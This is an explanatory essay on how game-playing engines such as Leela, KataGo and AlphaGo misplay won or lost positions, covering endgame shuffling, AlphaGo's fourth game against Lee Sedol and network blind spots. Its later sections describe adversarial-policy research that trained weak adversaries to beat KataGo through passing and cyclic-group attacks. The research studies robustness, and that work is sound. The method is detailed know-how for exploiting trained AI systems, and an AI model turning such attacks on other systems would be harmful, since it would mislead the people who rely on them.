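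Oliver Brausch, who wrote the engine OliThink, posted an example in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). In a game played on 8 May 2020, Leela had been winning against Stockfish 11 since about move 40. Stockfish's count was mate in 26 moves at move 93 and mate in seven by move 128. Leela then promoted its last pawn to a rook instead of a queen. Eight moves later it left its knight where the black king could take it, which lengthened the mate from 12 moves to 19 by Stockfish's count. Leela gave mate on move 192, 49 moves after losing the knight and just inside the fifty-move limit.

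Brausch noticed that Leela played such endings properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. This fits the explanation, because as long as the limit is far away, an aimless rook move wins just as surely as a purposeful one. Once the search reaches far enough ahead to include the draw, aimless moves score lower and the engine finds the mate.

Tablebases, databases that give the correct result of every position with only a few pieces, don't necessarily help. A user complained in *Leela endgame training?* that an early Leela played aimlessly in an elementary queen ending even with tablebases. The user suspected a fault in the program, and there may have been one, but marking twenty moves as winning doesn't make an engine prefer the fastest.

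When Leela sacrificed queens and promoted pawns to a rook and a knight in a won game against the engine Chiron, these moves may have scored about the same as the alternatives, which would be enough to explain them. Some spectators called it "trolling", and SmurfOnSteroids, in *Theory*, argued that Leela played this way to avoid calculating stalemates.

### Adding points to the objective

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tried the obvious repair in Go, which is to maximise the margin. In *Leela Zero Score*, they trained a 9 by 9 version of Leela Zero on the score difference alone for 1.4 million self-play games. The engine lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, despite having a clear advantage in several. In balanced positions it repeatedly pushed for more points when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It was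 also reluctant to sacrifice a few stones for a larger gain. The network was weaker overall than comparable engines, so the score objective may not explain every loss. But one would expect that objective to make an engine push too hard, as adding a third move to the earlier example shows.

| Move | Possible results | Chance of winning | Average margin | KataGo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (90%), −1 (10%) | 90% | +0.8 | 0.81 |
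| B | +10 (80%), −10 (20%) | 80% | +6 | 0.66 |
| C | +40 (40%), −10 (60%) | 40% | +10 | −0.17 |

An engine that maximises the average margin plays C and loses most of its games.

KataGo's objective is a compromise, which produces the last column. A win counts +1 and a loss −1, and Wu adds a smaller term for the score:

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / B)

Here x is the final margin, B is the width of the board, and c sets the weight of the score. Wu lowered c from 0.5 to 0.3 during training. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin it currently expects. The table uses c = 0.3, B = 19 and, for simplicity, x₀ = 0.

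The arctangent flattens out for large margins, so the score term can never add more than 0.3, while a win and a loss are 2 apart. KataGo therefore still plays A. If A and B both won 99% of the time, their totals would be 0.99 and 1.07 and KataGo would play B. Even where the repair works as intended, KataGo with these settings would give up nearly four percentage points of winning chance for the nine extra points.

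Wu added the score term to improve training as well as to tidy up endgames. Without it, the engine sometimes loses territory that it could easily save, which adds noise to the training data about who ends up owning each part of the board. Moves that gain points in a decided game are also likely to be good in a close one, so the policy can still learn from them. In Wu's tests, the score term made training more efficient overall.

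SAI handles the problem by evaluating moves as if the opponent had received bonus points, so that even in a lopsided game each point noticeably affects the estimated chance of winning. Morandin et al. measured how this changes SAI's win rate and winning margin. Playing White against itself, SAI normally won 69.2% of games, by an average of 8.9 points. With a strong adjustment whenever it was ahead, the average margin rose to 22.4 points but the win rate fell to 52.5%. A mild adjustment, used only when its chance of winning was above 70%, raised the margin to 16.5 points and left the win rate at 66.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

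Neither repair deals with handicap games, in which White starts so far behind that every move looks lost against an equal opponent. KataGo 1.3 added a setting for these games called playoutDoublingAdvantage. In special training games, one side searched more than the other, and the network learned to fight opponents that read less deeply and resist those that read more deeply. With the setting, White's estimated chances against a weaker opponent are no longer close to zero, so the search can again distinguish promising complications from hopeless ones. According to the release notes, KataGo may "overplay a little" with this setting.

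### Teaching a chess engine to finish

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a corresponding fix for chess six days before Brausch's game, which used an older version. A new output, the moves-left head, predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would shorten wins and reduce "shuffling" in both matches and training games.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus for a shorter win can add at most 0.03 to a move's value, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). It applies only when the value is above 0.80 or below −0.80, so it doesn't affect close games. When Leela is losing, the bonus goes to moves that make the game last longer. This is a crude way to resist, but it gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

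Another option limits Leela to the tablebase-winning moves with the shortest path to a capture or pawn move. It is off by default, and the developers describe the resulting play as faster but "not necessarily" optimal. Leela also has a contempt setting, which adjusts its predictions for an opponent with a lower rating, much as KataGo's handicap setting does.

### Slack, blunders and gambles

When an engine leaves a knight where the king can take it, a spectator can't tell from the move alone whether the engine still has many ways to win or has just thrown the game away. Comparing the exact result before and after the move shows which it is. Leela's lost knight was harmless because a king and rook still beat a lone king. *Endgame analysis*, another forum thread, reports that some of Leela's networks could throw the win away when there were many ways to win. An engine that has learned to treat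 all winning moves alike still has to recognise which moves win, and it can get this wrong when a position is close to the boundary between winning and not winning.

In 2018 Leela failed to beat the engine Pedone with a rook and pawn against a bishop. Stockfish still gave Leela an advantage of more than a pawn, but the tablebase showed that the position was a draw. One poster thought Leela had been winning earlier and had exchanged pieces too soon. If so, the exchange was the blunder, and the later shuffling made no difference. Confirming this would require knowing whether Leela was winning before the exchange.

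Haque et al. (2021) used tablebases to check Leela's endgame moves in this way. Husna and Müller (2024) checked KataGo's moves in late Go endgames against an exact solver, which splits the board into independent areas and calculates what each move gains. Where no exact solution is available, moves have to be checked with a stronger engine. Irpan suggested suspecting consolidation if the engine goes on to win. This is a fair first guess, but the final result is weak evidence, because an engine can also win when its opponent misses a blunder.

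A gamble from a lost position is best judged by how often it wins against opponents of the relevant strength, compared with quieter resistance. Researchers can estimate both rates by playing the position out many times against weaker engines. Exact results don't help, because they classify every move in a lost position as losing. A threat that every opponent answers is a practical error if it uses up a resource that might have mattered later.

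The engine's logged evaluations help narrow down the reason for a strange move. They are much better evidence than the style of play, which Irpan found only loosely related to AlphaGo's estimates. If the engine put its chance of winning at 3%, a wild move is probably a gamble or one of the empty threats described above. At 97%, a strange move may be slack or a blunder that the engine hasn't detected, and the log alone isn't enough to tell which.

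## AlphaGo's collapse in game four

AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 13 March 2016, is one of the few famous engine failures for which the developers revealed some of the logged evaluations. AlphaGo had already won the match by taking the first three games. In the fourth, it responded wrongly to an unexpected move, continued to rate its chances highly for several more moves, and then played so badly that professionals struggled to understand its moves. The wrong response and the later bad moves probably had different causes.

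### The position before move 78

AlphaGo played Black, and White received 7.5 points of komi. Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of one minute each. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that Lee was in his last overtime period for nearly two hours, with at most a minute for each move.

Lee planned to take territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build a large framework of stones in the middle, and invade it at the last minute. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match in English, told the American Go E-Journal that Lee had been trying this since the second game without success.

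The plan seemed to be failing again. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, described AlphaGo's position in the first half of the game as strong. Lee had a group of stones inside the framework and would lose unless he achieved something there.

### The wedge and the reply

At move 78, Lee put a stone on L11, between two black stones near the middle of the board. Go players name points by column letter and row number, skipping the letter I.

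| | J | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | empty | empty | empty | Black | Black |
| 11 | empty | Black | **White 78** | Black | White |
| 10 | empty | **Black 79** | better reply | empty | White |
| 9 | White | empty | Black | empty | White |

The new stone had two liberties, L12 above it and L10 below. Black's strongest reply was L10, which would have put the stone in atari, threatening to capture it on the next move. AlphaGo instead played K10, the centre of the board. *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), posted on a Go forum that day, noted that White's group eventually broke out of the framework.

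Hassabis posted on Twitter while the game was still going on. His first message, quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, placed the trouble at move 87. He then corrected himself, saying that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo had only come to "that realisation" around move 87. In a further clarification, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he said that words like "realisation" referred only to the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 "and then dived on move 87".

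### Moves 87 to 180

After its mistake, AlphaGo played appropriate moves from 83 to 85 but a series of very bad ones from 87 to 101, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. By the same account, Lee had taken the lead by move 92, and An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game for the website Go Game Guru, considered move 105 the final losing move.

Several of these moves (87, 89, 93 and 101) were mistakes because they lengthened a chain on the right side that never escaped. White's replies strengthened the stones around the chain, and White captured all eight of its stones shortly before the end of the game.

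Other moves destroyed resources that AlphaGo might have needed. A weak position in Go often contains aji, possibilities that don't work yet but may later. Apetresc complained that AlphaGo threw away all the aji it had. Moves such as P14 and O11 also used up Black's ko threats, because White could answer them. A player who is behind especially needs ko threats, because a ko is one of the few ways to turn a lost game around.

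AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move 180.

### Whether the wedge worked

The Chinese professional Gu Li called the wedge a divine move, and Redmond said it had enabled Lee to win. But most of the professionals who looked at L10 concluded that the wedge fails against it. Kim Myungwan found no good reply for White to L10 during a live broadcast for the American Go Association, and neither did Zhang Dongyue in a later video. An worked out what he considered Black's strongest line and also concluded that the wedge fails. Cho Hyeyeon wrote that the wedge "didn't work" even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position.

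Even so, the game would have stayed close enough to continue in one variation posted on the forum, in which White cuts Black's territory at the top by about 10 points and gains about 15 on the right. Some professionals also suggested during live commentary that the wedge might have worked if Lee had first played G11, according to *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero*, a forum thread.

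Lee told the press conference that he had looked for an alternative to the wedge and found none, and that the praise for it puzzled him. Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, first called the wedge a bluff but then withdrew the word, because a bluff is a move that a player chooses over a better one. Withdrawing it seems right, because if White was already lost, the wedge couldn't be an error against perfect play, and it was an excellent practical choice.

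Later engines also evaluate Black's position as fine. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the wedge. An early network of Leela Zero, however, made AlphaGo's mistake. In the "God move" thread's analysis of the position before move 78, it gave Black a winning chance of over 80% and never considered the wedge in about 5 million playouts (roughly the same thing as visits). Once the wedge was on the board, Leela Zero answered just as AlphaGo had, even after a million playouts.

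Leela Zero then played both sides. Black's moves matched AlphaGo's until move 83, where Leela Zero chose a different point, and Black went on to win. One game of an engine against itself is weak evidence, since both sides share the same blind spots, but the result fits the professionals' view that Lee was not yet ahead. Move 79 may have given up most of AlphaGo's advantage without losing the game, in which case AlphaGo lost because of its terrible moves after move 87. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had already fallen by then, but that estimate had just been far too high.

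### One chance in 10,000

Google reported after the match that the wedge had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, so the figure presumably comes from that network. A popular explanation of the loss is that the search hardly examined the wedge because its probability was so low.

Under the selection rule, an unvisited move with policy probability P gets a bonus of c · P · √N after N visits to the position. Suppose the search puts White's winning chance at 30% with the best ordinary move and would initially put it at 20% with the wedge. The wedge gets its first visit when its bonus covers the 0.10 difference. With c = 1, and ignoring the leading move's own small bonus, this takes N = (0.10 / P)² visits.

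| Policy probability | Visits to the position before the search tries the move |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the probability makes the wait a hundred times longer. The visits counted here are only those to the position after move 77, one of many positions in the tree. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AlphaGo could have missed the wedge completely when it was choosing move 77.

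This explanation wrongly treats missing the wedge as the mistake. If L10 refutes the wedge, AlphaGo lost nothing by allowing it. The wedge's policy probability no longer mattered once Lee had played it, because AlphaGo's next search started with the stone already on the board.

The low probability could still have done some harm indirectly. An engine can keep the part of its search tree below the move its opponent plays, so it normally starts its next search with a lot of work already done. Uberdude, a strong amateur in the discussion with Solomon, pointed out that AlphaGo would have had almost nothing stored for the wedge. A human player would have stopped to think, but AlphaGo took its usual minute or so, according to a chart shared by another poster, yoyoma.

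More time probably wouldn't have helped AlphaGo, as yoyoma argued, because its evaluation didn't drop until move 87. AlphaGo searched again before moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position closer to the bad outcome, and apparently still missed it. Leela Zero's million playouts also suggest that more time wouldn't have helped.

A better version of the explanation is that the policy network may also have given very low probabilities to the White moves that punish K10, which would have led the search to neglect those moves and overrate K10. David Ormerod of Go Game Guru suspected a weakness of this sort, in which the search drops a line that turns out to be decisive. This is plausible, but Google's figure covers only the wedge and can't confirm it. The search can also still choose a move with such a low probability, since Google gave the same figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second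 game.

DW reports that Lee thought AlphaGo was weaker with Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. His point about unexpected moves fits this game well, but the one about Black is less convincing because AlphaGo had won the second game with Black.

### A known delusion

The AlphaGo team knew before the match that something like this could happen. David Silver, who led the research, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver* that AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion in around one game in five. He describes a delusion as a hole in AlphaGo's knowledge that kept it from fully understanding a position for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far above any human when it had no delusion, but "the opposite was true" when it had one.

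Just before the match, the members of the team held up fingers to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. Silver held up four, on the basis of this rate. The arithmetic supports him, if one assumes that delusions strike games independently and that AlphaGo loses exactly the games with a delusion:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% |
| 4–1 | 41% |
| Two or more losses | 26% |

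So 4–1 was the most likely score, and a clean sweep would have been mildly lucky. AlphaGo had about a 6% chance of losing the match, which would have taken three delusions.

According to beSUCCESS, Hassabis said after the loss that weaknesses are hard to find "from internal evaluations alone", which was why DeepMind had come to Seoul. Silver's account suggests a narrower problem, since internal tests had shown how often AlphaGo went wrong, but the team couldn't say which positions would cause it. They went into the match knowing the fault was still there. Silver had already thought of training an engine purely by self-play, but everyone was too busy preparing for Lee to try it.

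A delusion is the best explanation for the record from move 79 to move 86. The value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% when the position had become much worse than that, and repeated searches did not correct the error. Eight moves is rather short for a delusion, since Silver describes them as lasting tens of moves, but this one may have begun before the wedge.

Overestimation doesn't explain AlphaGo's moves after move 87 nearly as well. By then its estimate had fallen, so it was no longer overrating its position, at least not by as much. In Silver's account, AlphaGo started to behave oddly only after the evaluation "just tumbled".

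### Whether self-play removed the delusions

Silver attributed the errors partly to the human games AlphaGo had learned from and partly to the search and the learning method. His remedy was more self-play, because an engine that overrates a position will sooner or later play it out and lose, and training then lowers the estimate. Silver applied this idea fully in AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, used no human games, and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0.

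That result is evidence that AlphaGo Zero rarely lost games to delusions. If it had been losing one game in five to them, the chance of 100 straight wins would have been about 1 in 5 billion. Even at 3 losses in 100, the chance would have been only about 1 in 20. But the score doesn't reflect delusions that the opponent failed to punish, or those in positions that neither engine would ever steer towards. An adversary beat KataGo, which also learned by self-play.

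Fridman asked whether correcting one error might create others. Silver agreed that it does, but said that self-improvement in a two-player game still leads to perfect play in the end if the system has enough capacity, such as a table with a separate entry for every position. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so no such table can exist. A neural network has to generalize across similar-looking positions, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. Silver also made the falsifiable prediction that the same algorithm with much more computing power would beat its predecessor 100–0, and would in turn lose 100–0 to a later version. Those results would show greater strength, but rare delusions could still survive.

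### An answer too deep in the tree

Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, gave a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. yoyoma transcribed the slide about game four in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a discussion of the talk started by wineandgolover. Huang offered two explanations, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, because the answer was too deep in the search tree. The other was a weakness of the value network, because the training set had too few similar positions.

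These explanations are largely compatible. No search reaches the end of a complicated fight, so the value network has to evaluate the positions where the search stops. AlphaGo needed either a search deep enough to reach the refutation of K10 or a value network accurate enough to detect the danger earlier, but had neither.

Huang said that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly, and yoyoma's impression was that the team had mostly just trained it more. If so, the fix suggests that the networks were the more practical problem to address. Training improves them without changing the search rule, although a better policy network also guides the search toward better lines. During the questions, somebody asked Huang how many more weaknesses of this kind the network had, which correcting one position could not show.

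In the best-known form of the horizon effect, an engine makes sacrifices to push a loss beyond the reach of its search. This doesn't fit move 79, when AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was high and its search had found no loss to postpone. The horizon effect fits the later moves better, since forcing moves can leave a bad outcome unexplored in a search tree of limited size. If that happened, AlphaGo's estimate should have risen a little with each forcing move and dropped again after Lee's answer. Hassabis mentioned only one drop in his messages, so this explanation remains untested.

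### Playing for a mistake

Mile Gu, in an explanation published by 9to5Google, attributed the strange moves to desperation, much as Irpan did. On this account, when AlphaGo is losing, it plays moves that work only if its opponent misses the one correct reply. This can't account for move 79, which AlphaGo played when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, but it otherwise fits the timing very well, because the other bad moves began when the estimate fell.

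AlphaGo gambled because it was losing, but the gambles were poor. Lee was unlikely to overlook a direct threat to his stones, even with only a minute per move, and each failed threat left AlphaGo with fewer chances. A strong human in the same position would have kept the ko threats and complicated the game. Many of AlphaGo's moves were therefore practical errors, even if the game was already lost.

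AlphaGo's estimates seem to have remained inaccurate after the dive. Wikipedia's article reports that AlphaGo resigned because its estimated chance of winning had fallen below 20%. If that threshold applied throughout, the estimate must have been above 20% for most of the roughly 90 moves after move 87. Silver's recollection that AlphaGo suddenly had "no chance" would then be too strong, and AlphaGo would not have been choosing at random among moves that all scored close to zero. The empty threats may have kept the estimate up, because the search's average includes replies that no professional would play.

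### What onlookers could see

AlphaGo and most of the people watching missed the mistake at move 79. An, who held the second-highest professional rank, admitted that he hadn't seen L10 during the game. The Korean commentators didn't discuss it, and neither did Gu Li or Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, when they went over the wedge in their own broadcasts. Even Hassabis, who had access to AlphaGo's evaluations, first blamed move 87.

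Kim did find the right reply live, without an engine's help, so it was not completely hidden. Uberdude was surprised that An had missed it, because putting the stone in atari is one of the first things a Go player tries. The hard part was reading far enough ahead to see that L10 works and K10 doesn't.

AlphaGo's errors after move 87 were easier to recognise than its error at move 79, because people could see without a stronger engine that it was adding stones to a chain it could not save. Yoon (2016), in *Go champion strikes back to score first victory against AI*, reported from Seoul that AlphaGo had repeated several "strange" moves. 3DTested's *Lee Sedol Wins Fourth Match Against AlphaGo AI* reports that professional commentators found them surprisingly weak.

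The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* reports that some commentators still wondered whether the baffling moves were mistakes or another unusual strategy that would eventually work, as had happened earlier that week. Hassabis's messages made it clear to anyone following them that the moves were mistakes. Two days later, in the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its stones die and looked like another blunder. Fan, Gu and Zhou report in *Game 5* that this time AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed, and it won the game.

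## Positions that Go networks misread, and the attacks that find them

Aja Huang suspected that AlphaGo misplayed its fourth game against Lee partly because its value network had seen too few similar positions in training. Later Go engines have had the same trouble with several recognisable kinds of position. Because these mistakes recur, researchers can study them more closely than a single lost game.

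### Ladders, large chains and long openings

The ladder is often the first tactic that a Go beginner learns. The attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends it, and the attacker threatens again from the other side. Each player has only one move that continues the sequence, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The defender loses every stone in the ladder if it reaches the edge or the attacker's stones. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones first, the defender escapes, and the attacker's surrounding stones are usually left too weak to defend.

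A ladder has almost no branches, but it can last for dozens of moves, and one stone on the far side of the board can decide it. The network has to learn that this distant stone matters. The search can play the ladder out, but must do so again in every variation where it comes up. According to Wang and colleagues, whose survey of known weaknesses draws largely on discussions with Wu, engines sometimes get ladders wrong even with thousands of visits per move. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that even the superhuman ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders.

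Ladders are also hard to find inside the networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used the internal activity of two Go networks to predict which terms appeared in human comments on a position. Of the four patterns tested, ladders were by far the hardest to predict. But some networks do learn something about them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traces Leela Zero's judgement of ladders to a very small part of its network.

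KataGo's developers fixed the network's misreading of ladders with a separate hand-written routine that reads them and gives the result to the network as an input. As a result, KataGo searches less deeply when a ladder doesn't work, even though chasing it is occasionally right because it gains moves that kill another group. The fix is still worthwhile because ordinary ladders are far more common.

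Engines have missed that a very large chain was about to lose its last liberty, in positions where an intermediate player would easily have seen it. Leela Zero's users collected several examples. Wu, commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, takes these as a sign that the networks never learn a general method of counting liberties, and instead learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work but fail in rare cases. KataGo has a hand-written routine that supplies the counts.

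A third group of mistakes comes from a few very complicated openings. The best-known is Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a joseki (a standard sequence of moves in a corner) in which a player who doesn't know certain unusual moves falls behind. No simple routine can supply those moves, so KataGo's developers changed its training. *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks trained with 5–10% of starting positions taken from human games and other outside sources. Some positions also came with a "hint", a promising move that the search had to examine more deeply. The developers warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker against the old ones, perhaps because the new networks had to learn shapes that rarely come up in self-play.

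Wu had used a more extreme version of this method on a single problem that every modern engine got wrong, number 120 in the classical Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, describes a week of training on 28 GPUs in which about 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem.

People also find that problem extremely hard, so an engine that fails it has a blind spot but hasn't made an absurd mistake like misreading a ladder. All of these repairs depended on somebody first noticing the error.

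### A position with a simple winning rule

Wang and colleagues built a position by hand to show how badly KataGo can handle an easy problem. Black has several separate columns of stones and will capture a large white group if all the columns connect. To win, Black only needs to connect two columns as soon as White plays between them, and otherwise connect any two that are still apart.

When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Black finds it hard to follow the rule for so long without a mistake. Even a small error rate could explain the losses. If Black had to answer ten threats and answered each one correctly 95% of the time, it would lose about 40% of the games.

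This position would never come up in a real game. Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for more natural ones in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They took positions from games and added two moves that barely changed who was winning but led the engine to make an obvious mistake. They found such positions in at least 58% of the games they selected.

Wang and colleagues object that these tests are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so the altered record implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Bringing about a misread position by ordinary play is harder and more informative.

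### Training the adversary

To find positions that KataGo misreads, Wang and colleagues kept its network fixed and trained an adversary in games against it, a method they call victim-play. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary's network started with random weights and was small, using about 2% as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

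The adversary also used a modified Monte Carlo tree search. An ordinary engine uses the same network to choose both players' moves in its search tree, which makes sense in self-play. The adversary used its own network on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it drew a move from KataGo's policy output. Suppose a trap fails against only one reply, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 3%. An ordinary search would concentrate on the correct reply and reject the trap, but the adversary's search would give it about a 97% chance of winning.

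The adversary's model of KataGo is imperfect because it leaves out KataGo's own search. A more accurate version runs that whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits, so Wang and colleagues trained with the simpler version. In a few games, the adversary reached a winning position and then lost it. When Wang and colleagues tested the more accurate search on five of these positions, it chose the right move in all of them, though one took 100,000 simulated visits.

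An adversary that starts with random moves would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, starting with old, weak versions of KataGo and moving to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, eventually to 131,072 visits per move.

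### The passing attack

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary, playing Black, secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's area. The adversary then passes. KataGo, far ahead by human scoring, passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, however, an empty region counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. A few stray black stones can therefore prevent White from scoring any of the empty points in a huge area, while Black still scores the corner. White could have avoided this by capturing those stones before passing.

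In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points but lost by 86. The adversary's own network predicted these results very accurately, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions, and KataGo had probably trained on too few of them.

Many Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because human players would have removed the stray stones and declared KataGo the winner. Lan and colleagues raise the same objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use, with its options for human-style play switched off. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), published by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI,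 adds that KataGo's immunity under human rules was largely luck.

KataGo did make an error under those rules, but the attack is weak evidence about superhuman engines, because a small amount of search (32 visits per move) was enough to make KataGo safe from it.

*Approximate exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar error in a copy of AlphaZero. AlphaZero rated its position as winning until the board was almost full, then passed and lost. Its policy gave passing such a low probability that the search didn't examine the pass until the very end. In one case the search eventually lowered its estimate for the pass to 0.23, but the pass already had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

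Wang and colleagues patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games. But the patch could also make KataGo lose stones in a seki, a standoff where whoever moves first loses their stones, because it had to play on even when the right move was to pass.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. The adversary learned to make KataGo build a large cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a closed loop, and then capture it. The attack worked just as well against the unpatched KataGo.

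| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but search clearly helps KataGo to some extent. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used for KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

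In the games published on *Cyclic attack*, a web page by FAR AI, the research organisation that led the work, the adversary usually wins by more than 100 points. When it fails to capture the loop, it can lose by more than 200 because it has given up most of the board to set the trap.

The adversary plays poorly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. It also played over 2,300 games on the public server KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

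Wang and colleagues report that partway through its training, before it discovered the loop, the adversary was capturing large groups of any shape after surrounding them with kos and with single stones that KataGo could have taken. This worked when KataGo played without search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. Meanwhile, the adversary was winning less often against an early, weak version of KataGo. That version probably recognized the danger no better, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

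### One game, move by move

Wang and colleagues analyse a typical game in which KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, starts with poor moves, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning rises above 90% before move 10. A strong human would also expect to win easily with Black.

At move 20, White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board, and any player would normally consider this group dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to Black. KataGo's strength there probably makes it more willing to ignore White's later moves in the area.

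From move 74, White uses the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Black's stones have formed a loop around them, and White slowly surrounds the loop from outside over the next hundred or so moves. Until White's move 189, Black can save the loop with a straightforward move and win by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even somebody who had played for a few months might find such a move. KataGo, playing Black, plays elsewhere, White plays move 189, and the loop can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

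In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% almost until the capture, but sometimes it swings wildly first. In one randomly chosen game, the estimate rose and fell repeatedly during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme.

### Why searching longer doesn't save the group

If the network rates a doomed loop of stones as safe, the estimate won't drop until the search finds the capture. The error therefore resembles the horizon effect, except that so much search is needed because the network misjudges the loop.

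An expert on the team picked ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits. It chose a correct move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary. The fully trained version had practised against much deeper search and set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits for each.

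### Counting around the loop

Wu's explanation starts from how KataGo's network passed information across the board. The network was convolutional, so in each layer a point mostly combined information from itself and its immediate neighbours. To judge a long chain, the network had to pass information along it one step at a time.

Suppose a network counts a chain's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, and the chain has six. If the chain has two ends, the total reaches six at the far end and stops. In a loop, the total returns to the first stone and keeps growing, to 12 after a second lap and 18 after a third, because the network doesn't track which stones it has already counted. The loop then looks extremely safe. A method that tracked this would be harder to learn, and large loops are so rare in self-play that the simple method almost never causes trouble.

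KataGo's hand-written liberty counts don't prevent this, because a group's safety also depends on its eyes and on how many preparatory moves the opponent needs before capturing it, which the network still has to work out. In his comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu suggests that the network also counts the same eye more than once, which could cause even worse errors. Groups with two or more eyes practically always survive in the training games, so a network that counts one eye twice would predict with certainty that the group will survive.

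Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop itself was responsible by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In each pair, they changed the colour or place of one or two stones so that the loop was closed in one position and open in the other. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by a point at most, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

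They also looked at the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. Each layer has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The activations for closed and open loops were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs of positions, but not in a fourth pair, where the loop was already open and the change did not affect it.

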